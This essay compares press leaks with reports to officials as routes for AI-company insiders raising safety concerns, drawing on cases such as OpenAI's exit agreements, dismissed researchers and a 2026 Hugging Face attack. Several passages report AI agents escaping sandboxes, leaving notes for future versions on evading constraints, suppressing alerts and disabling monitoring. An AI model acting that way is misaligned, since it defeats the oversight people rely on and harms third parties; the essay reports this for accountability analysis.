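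OpenAI still hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. An employer can have decent reasons to keep such details private, including the employees' privacy and the secrecy of the information. But silence can also benefit the employer. As thezvi points out, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, and this made OpenAI look worse.

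The researchers' history fits either account. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so, which suggests that the company tolerated open criticism. But by September he and Balesni had become more troublesome to the company, as they were pressing for limits on the kind of model it was about to sell. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because they are a sensible precaution against hackers but also destroy the evidence that could show what someone did or didn't share.

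If any of the three sued under SB 53, they could argue that their warnings to managers about models that couldn't be monitored were protected reports of a catastrophic risk. If they showed that those warnings contributed to their firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for how they handled information. It would then have to explain the firing in much more detail than it has so far, perhaps in private arbitration.

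No such claim seems to be public. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, why it was a reason to fire them, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any. Three days after that deadline, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack and the company's safety practices, but Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) doesn't mention the dismissals.

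### Talking to outside evaluators

The dismissals show how exposed an employee can be when sharing information with an outside evaluator. METR is neither a newspaper nor an authority, so a conversation with its staff isn't a protected disclosure under SB 53 and isn't covered by a reporter's shield law. The employee's main defence is that the employer authorised the conversation. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI had authorised theirs, and OpenAI says they broke its rules.

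Both statements could be true, because an employer can authorise a conversation but forbid certain subjects or apps. Greenblatt's position may have added to the confusion, since he worked for Redwood Research, helped METR investigate OpenAI and was publicly campaigning for limits on opaque models. Permission to discuss one of these subjects with him didn't necessarily cover the others. An employee in this situation should get the permission in writing, including what they may share and how, and keep to the company's own messaging tools, which let the company read everything but also preserve proof of what the employee said.

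Anthropic has stated more clearly what its employees may share. When it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it said its employees should share information with them, except for certain categories, such as model architectures. So an Anthropic researcher can point to a published rule if a manager objects to an ordinary conversation about safety tests.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It says they will have access to some of the resources its own researchers use and can talk to the staff responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But in many cases OpenAI can choose which staff they speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's publisher is suing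 OpenAI.)

These terms make the assessors a poor choice for an employee who wants to raise a concern secretly. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with someone who contacts it without OpenAI's advance approval, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This may help the assessors, but the company would still learn who wanted to talk.

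Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. An employee could therefore help an assessor decide where to look, but only if OpenAI had approved the conversation. Employees who want to stay anonymous would be better off asking a lawyer to contact an authority.

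### The evaluator's exposure

Suppose 15 people in the invented case know that the company cut its biological tests from six weeks to five days. A story giving both figures would narrow the company's search for the source to those 15 and anyone they had told. If the evaluator had already objected in an email to a manager, the company would probably start with the evaluator. The evaluator could ask the reporter to write only that the company had "sharply reduced" its testing, which would widen the search but make the story easier to deny.

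The evaluator's lawyer could instead send the Attorney General a letter with both figures, without naming the evaluator. The company wouldn't see the letter, but if an official called the company within the week to ask about five-day tests, it would realize that someone had talked. If the company then identified and fired the evaluator, the evaluator could sue under SB 53, provided the report met the law's conditions. The case might take years, but a press source in the same position would normally have no claim.

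An outside contractor who knows the same figures may have no claim under SB 53 whichever channel they use. Their safety depends mostly on staying unidentified, so they have less reason than the evaluator to prefer an official. A letter to the Attorney General would still reveal less to the company than a newspaper story. But if the contractor thinks the Attorney General won't act before the launch, they may reasonably decide that a story that hides their identity well is worth the extra risk.

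## Which channel brings faster and stronger action

Companies often respond to a news story within days, while an agency may take months to do anything the public can see. But most of the quick responses are easy ones, such as dropping a contract clause or blocking a few prompts. Bigger results, such as a product recall or a state lawsuit, need officials, who often act after reading about a problem in the press. This evidence comes from eight well-known cases, and cases tend to become well known because they led to action.

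The table includes only the official steps that became public. An agency can investigate for months without announcing it.

| Case | Disclosure | First company response | First public official step | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Vox, 17 May 2024 | Sam Altman promised changes the next day | Five senators wrote to OpenAI on 22 July 2024 | OpenAI dropped the threat to equity and most non-disparagement terms |
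| OpenAI's shortened safety tests | Financial Times, 11 April 2025 | OpenAI defended its testing in the same story | None known | None visible |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Reuters, 14 August 2025 | Meta deleted passages before publication | A senator opened an inquiry on 15 August | Tighter limits on teenagers' use of Meta's chatbots |
| Complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements | Letter to the SEC, 1 July 2024; press reports from 13 July | OpenAI said it had already changed its exit terms | The same senators' letter of 22 July | No public SEC case |
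| Frances Haugen and Facebook | Wall Street Journal, from 13 September 2021; complaints to the SEC | Facebook paused its plans for a children's Instagram on 27 September | Senate hearing, 30 September | State lawsuits in October 2023 |
| Shane Jones and Microsoft | Internal reports, December 2023; letters to senators, January 2024; public letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 6 March 2024 | Microsoft blocked some prompts within days of the public letter | The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter | New filters; the product stayed on sale |
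| Lukasz Krupski and Tesla | Handelsblatt, 25 May 2023; reports to US regulators | Tesla demanded that the newspaper delete the files | The Dutch data protection authority began looking into it on 26 May | Possibly a share in the US recall of 2 million cars |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face itself, 16 July 2026 | OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August | California's lawsuit, still undecided |

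### Why OpenAI changed its contracts but not its tests

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI told departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo had already described his refusal on LessWrong, an online forum. AIWI cites a post there saying that more than 500 former employees were bound by such terms. The day after the Vox story, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would never take back anyone's vested equity and would fix the paperwork. Within a week OpenAI was releasing most former staff from the terms.

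Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI "backed down in the face of media coverage", and the timing supports this. But Altman said the company had already been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month. Vox then published company documents with executives' signatures, which made it harder for the executives to say they hadn't known. Some change may have been coming anyway, but publicity probably made it faster and extended it to people who had already signed.

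OpenAI gave up very little by making the change. By its own account, it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so it lost the threat of doing so rather than any money. Many of the people with reason to be angry still worked there and would one day have to sign the same papers. This fits Wiblin's theory that AI companies fear their own staff's disapproval.

The number of people who benefited is less clear. AIWI reports that only five former employees have publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI wrote to former staff individually, so many others may have received a release and kept quiet.

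OpenAI reacted very differently in April 2025, when eight people told the Financial Times that it had cut its safety tests from months to days. According to AIWI, the insiders also said that testers had once not found dangerous capabilities until two months into a six-month testing period, and that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. It released its next major model, o3, five days after the story. No legislator or agency seems to have taken up the matter.

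Longer tests would have delayed a product while competitors were releasing theirs, which costs far more than dropping a contract clause. Readers also could not tell whether automation had made up for the shorter testing time, whereas anyone can understand a threat to take someone's shares. No law set a minimum length for the tests.

The story may have had some effect that outsiders can't see. No public evidence connects the leak to the web page for safety test results that OpenAI opened a month later, or to SB 53, which California's legislators were already working on, and neither gives testers more time. This case is the most like the invented evaluator's and also the least encouraging.

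### What reports to officials achieved

OpenAI had already changed its exit agreements when lawyers for company insiders wrote to the SEC in July 2024. The lawyers argued that the old agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The complaint also reached Congress, and The Washington Post reported it on 13 July. Nine days later, five senators wrote to OpenAI with questions about its safety and employment practices. By early August, the company had said it had voided the terms for current and former employees.

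The SEC doesn't seem to have brought a public case against OpenAI over the agreements. The complaint had some chance of succeeding, though, since in September 2024 the SEC fined seven other companies a total of more than $3 million for breaking the same rule. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency looked into OpenAI and found too little, or asked for changes privately. The only visible official response came from the senators, who wrote after the press had reported the complaint.

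Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, took the same complaint to several channels in turn, so his case helps compare them. In December 2023 he told Microsoft that its image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. In January he wrote to senators and to the attorney general of Washington state. Microsoft didn't withdraw the product, and no official took public action against it. On 6 March 2024 he published letters to Microsoft's board and to the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, and CNBC ran a story the same day. Within about two days Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts.

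As far as anyone outside Microsoft could tell, three months of internal and private reports had less effect than one news story. But the March letter was also a complaint to the FTC, so Microsoft may have worried about the regulator as much as about CNBC's audience. The fix was also small. AIWI notes that Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the product off the market.

Lukasz Krupski's case had the strongest result of the eight, if he deserves credit for it. In May 2023, the German business newspaper Handelsblatt published stories based on about 100 gigabytes of Tesla's internal files. AIWI says Krupski's safety reports to US regulators triggered federal investigations and contributed to the recall of 2 million vehicles that Tesla announced that December. However, the main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system began in August 2021, after Teslas crashed into parked emergency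 vehicles. Krupski may well have given the regulator useful evidence, but he probably didn't start that investigation.

### How leaks reach officials

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to AIWI, Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them and before the story appeared. A reporter's questions therefore prompted the fastest response in the table, before the public could react, although Meta presumably expected anger.

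Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry the next day. Eleven days after the story, 44 attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies "after reports of sexually inappropriate interactions between AI chatbots and children", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The attorneys general warned the companies that they had legal duties to children as consumers. The source did not have to persuade an official, or even know which office was responsible.

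The leak about Meta also affected OpenAI. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, then met OpenAI and wrote to its board. They repeated the concerns about children, cited further news reports that linked chatbot conversations to suicides, and pointed out that OpenAI's plan to restructure was "subject to review". They had more leverage over OpenAI than over Meta because OpenAI needed their approval at the time.

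Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. By then it also faced lawsuits over child safety, so the leak was only one source of pressure.

After the attack on Hugging Face, anonymous sources instead gave officials details to ask about. On 24 July 2026, Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that OpenAI had taken at least a week to realise that its own agent was responsible. Three sources said an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. One said monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

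Ten days later, 15 attorneys general quoted these claims in a letter to Altman, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any such notes and any internal complaints about the safeguards around testing, and demanded that it not punish anyone for protected whistleblowing. One of them, Alabama's Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

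Some of Reuters' sources may have worked outside OpenAI, since the reporters described several only as familiar with the investigation. OpenAI's announcement had already drawn worldwide attention, so the attorneys general would probably have written to the company anyway. But without these sources, they probably wouldn't have known to ask for the notes. Someone with no power to make a company hand over a document can, by talking to a reporter, let officials who have that power know which document to request.

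### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. He sued the company on 16 November, 118 days after it admitted responsibility. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. His office may have begun work long before September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

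IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two general areas of law that Bonta relied on, neither of which was written for AI. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state claims that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second, public nuisance, covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

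None of the news coverage mentions a claim under SB 53. The law would have been of little use, partly because its reporting duty excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The choice of older laws could matter to insiders because California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of legal violations. An engineer who reports careless testing will have a much better claim to protection if a court accepts that it can be an unfair business practice or a public nuisance. No court has ruled on this yet, but an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the law was broken, and the Attorney General's endorsement of the theory would help show reasonable cause.

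The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter more for safety than the money it is also seeking. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites counted as one violation, the penalties would come to only $200,000 per defendant. But courts can count violations in other ways, and in 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual misleading communications.

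### Whether an insider helped California

No public account of the lawsuit mentions a report from an insider. Much of the known evidence came from OpenAI itself. According to IBTimes UK, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta used material OpenAI had published, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

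Official questions seem to have brought out facts that leaks had not. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the complaint, puts the number of incidents OpenAI had publicly disclosed at 27. If that figure is right (other coverage doesn't repeat it), investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that the company had kept from the public.

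But Bonta's office said OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions" about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

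The lack of any mention of an insider is weak evidence that there wasn't one. An office that had received a confidential report would have good reason not to mention it, and could still use it to decide which incidents to ask about. Bonta's staff asked anyone with information to come forward when they announced the subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and again when they sued.

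Insiders who spoke publicly had some influence on officials. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress urging it to regulate large AI models, citing "warnings from insiders" as well as the incidents. The warnings were a reason for the letter, though, rather than evidence in a lawsuit.

An insider could still matter a lot to the case. Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the best proof would be an employee who foresaw it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring may have foreseen it. If The New York Times describes their emails accurately, they would help the state show that OpenAI knew of the risk. Bonta knows the emails exist because somebody told a newspaper, and he can demand them from OpenAI.

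### Whether the disclosure caused the result

AIWI found "some form of company-level change" after all six named cases in its collection, but it chose them from more than 70 cases it had reviewed, so they may not be typical. People are also more likely to remember a leak that forced a company to apologise than one that got a day of coverage. Nobody has counted the AI safety leaks that changed nothing, and the story about OpenAI's tests is unlikely to be the only one.

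Claims about what a disclosure caused can go too far, even in a famous case. AIWI says Frances Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of the Online Safety Act in May 2021, before Haugen's documents first appeared that September. She spoke to legislators in London and Brussels while both laws were under debate, so she may have helped to strengthen them, but both would very probably exist without her.

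The American response to Haugen shows that stronger action can take years. She gave documents to The Wall Street Journal and Congress, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. Facebook paused its children's version of Instagram two weeks after the first story. State attorneys general announced an investigation in November 2021, and dozens of them sued in October 2023. The SEC hasn't announced any case based on her complaints. Because she used all three channels within a few weeks, we can't tell what any one would have achieved alone.

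Public dates can also make the press look like the cause of an inquiry that was already under way. On 30 September 2026, a senior official confirmed that the FTC was investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, although the public dates alone could suggest that the attack prompted it.

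The eight cases can show that publicity sometimes gets a fast response and that officials sometimes follow the press. But some confidential reports probably work without anyone finding out, so the cases can't show that a confidential report would have done worse.

Still, publicity probably influences agencies. Officials have limited staff and many complaints, and a news story that angers voters is hard to ignore. The attorneys general who wrote about Meta's chatbots cited news reports. Jones's private letters to politicians brought no visible result in the five weeks before he went public. An insider who wants an agency to act quickly may get more from a report and a news story together than from either alone, though the story may carry a legal risk that the report doesn't.

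Outside researchers and victims can also expose incidents, so the press isn't the only alternative to an agency. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim announced it. Outsiders don't risk losing a job at the company, but they can usually detect only the incidents that reach beyond it.

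### What speed costs

A reporter working quickly from anonymous sources can't always tell how the facts are related. Reuters said in its story about the Hugging Face attack that it could not establish whether the agent's notes or the disconnected monitoring had anything to do with the agent that later escaped. OpenAI said the reporting had "several inaccuracies" but didn't answer when Reuters asked what they were, so readers couldn't judge who was right.

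Ten days later, in an official letter, the 15 attorneys general listed both facts as "red flags" that had put OpenAI on notice, and left out what Reuters couldn't establish. This made an accusation out of Reuters' cautious reporting. The attorneys general may turn out to be right, and they did ask OpenAI to preserve the records that would settle the question.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. The request was understandable, since one test had escaped and attacked another company, but companies use these tests to find out what a model can do. According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off the model's safety filters to measure its hacking ability accurately. A long pause in testing could leave the company, and any official who later asks, knowing less about a dangerous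 model. A slower inquiry would have given officials more time to weigh that risk.

A leak can be accurate and still leave out context. Days of automated testing may find more than weeks of manual testing, or much less, and a source who sees only the schedule may not know which. OpenAI could have addressed this by publishing a comparison of the two methods. Without one, the story's readers had to decide whether to trust the alarmed sources or the company's reassurances.

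Large leaks can also harm people uninvolved in the wrongdoing. Tesla notified more than 75,000 current and former workers that the files given to Handelsblatt included their personal data. The newspaper said it wouldn't publish that data, but a source had already copied it without the workers' consent.

With AI models, technical details are the bigger worry. CNBC's story about Copilot Designer included some of the prompts that produced the worst images, so readers could try them until Microsoft blocked them. This probably did much less harm than a reporter would have done by publishing the agent's instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls or describing an unpatched flaw in a company's network. Reuters described the notes without printing the instructions, which was enough for the story and for the officials who read it.

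Delay can also cause harm. US regulators took more than two years from opening their Autopilot investigation to the recall, and Teslas stayed on the road throughout. An insider who believes people are in danger now can reasonably accept some risk of error to get a faster response.

### Nine days before a launch

Facebook paused its children's Instagram after Haugen's disclosures, so publicity can delay a product's launch. But the pause came two weeks after the first story, which would be too late for the evaluator. The quicker changes, to OpenAI's exit terms, Meta's chatbot rules and Microsoft's image prompts, didn't require delaying a launch. No disclosure in the table is known to have lengthened a safety test. When the 2025 sources complained about rushed tests, OpenAI launched on schedule.

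The evaluator's company may be most likely to restore the six-week tests if an outsider asks a question it doesn't want to answer. If a reporter asks on the third day why the biological tests lasted five days, executives have a chance to fix the problem before the story appears, as Meta did with its chatbot rules. The Attorney General's staff could have the same effect by asking for the test records, and they could also threaten a subpoena. No official is publicly known to have done this before an AI launch. The evaluator's lawyer could make such a request more likely by putting the launch date in the first line of the letter.

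A report to the Attorney General may be more useful after the launch. The evaluator can tell officials which test plans, emails and results exist, and officials can order the company to preserve them before anyone deletes them. If the model later helps someone cause harm, the records could show what the company knew and when. A newspaper story could also alert officials to these records, as Reuters' story did with the agent's notes, but the company would learn from it which records officials were likely to want.
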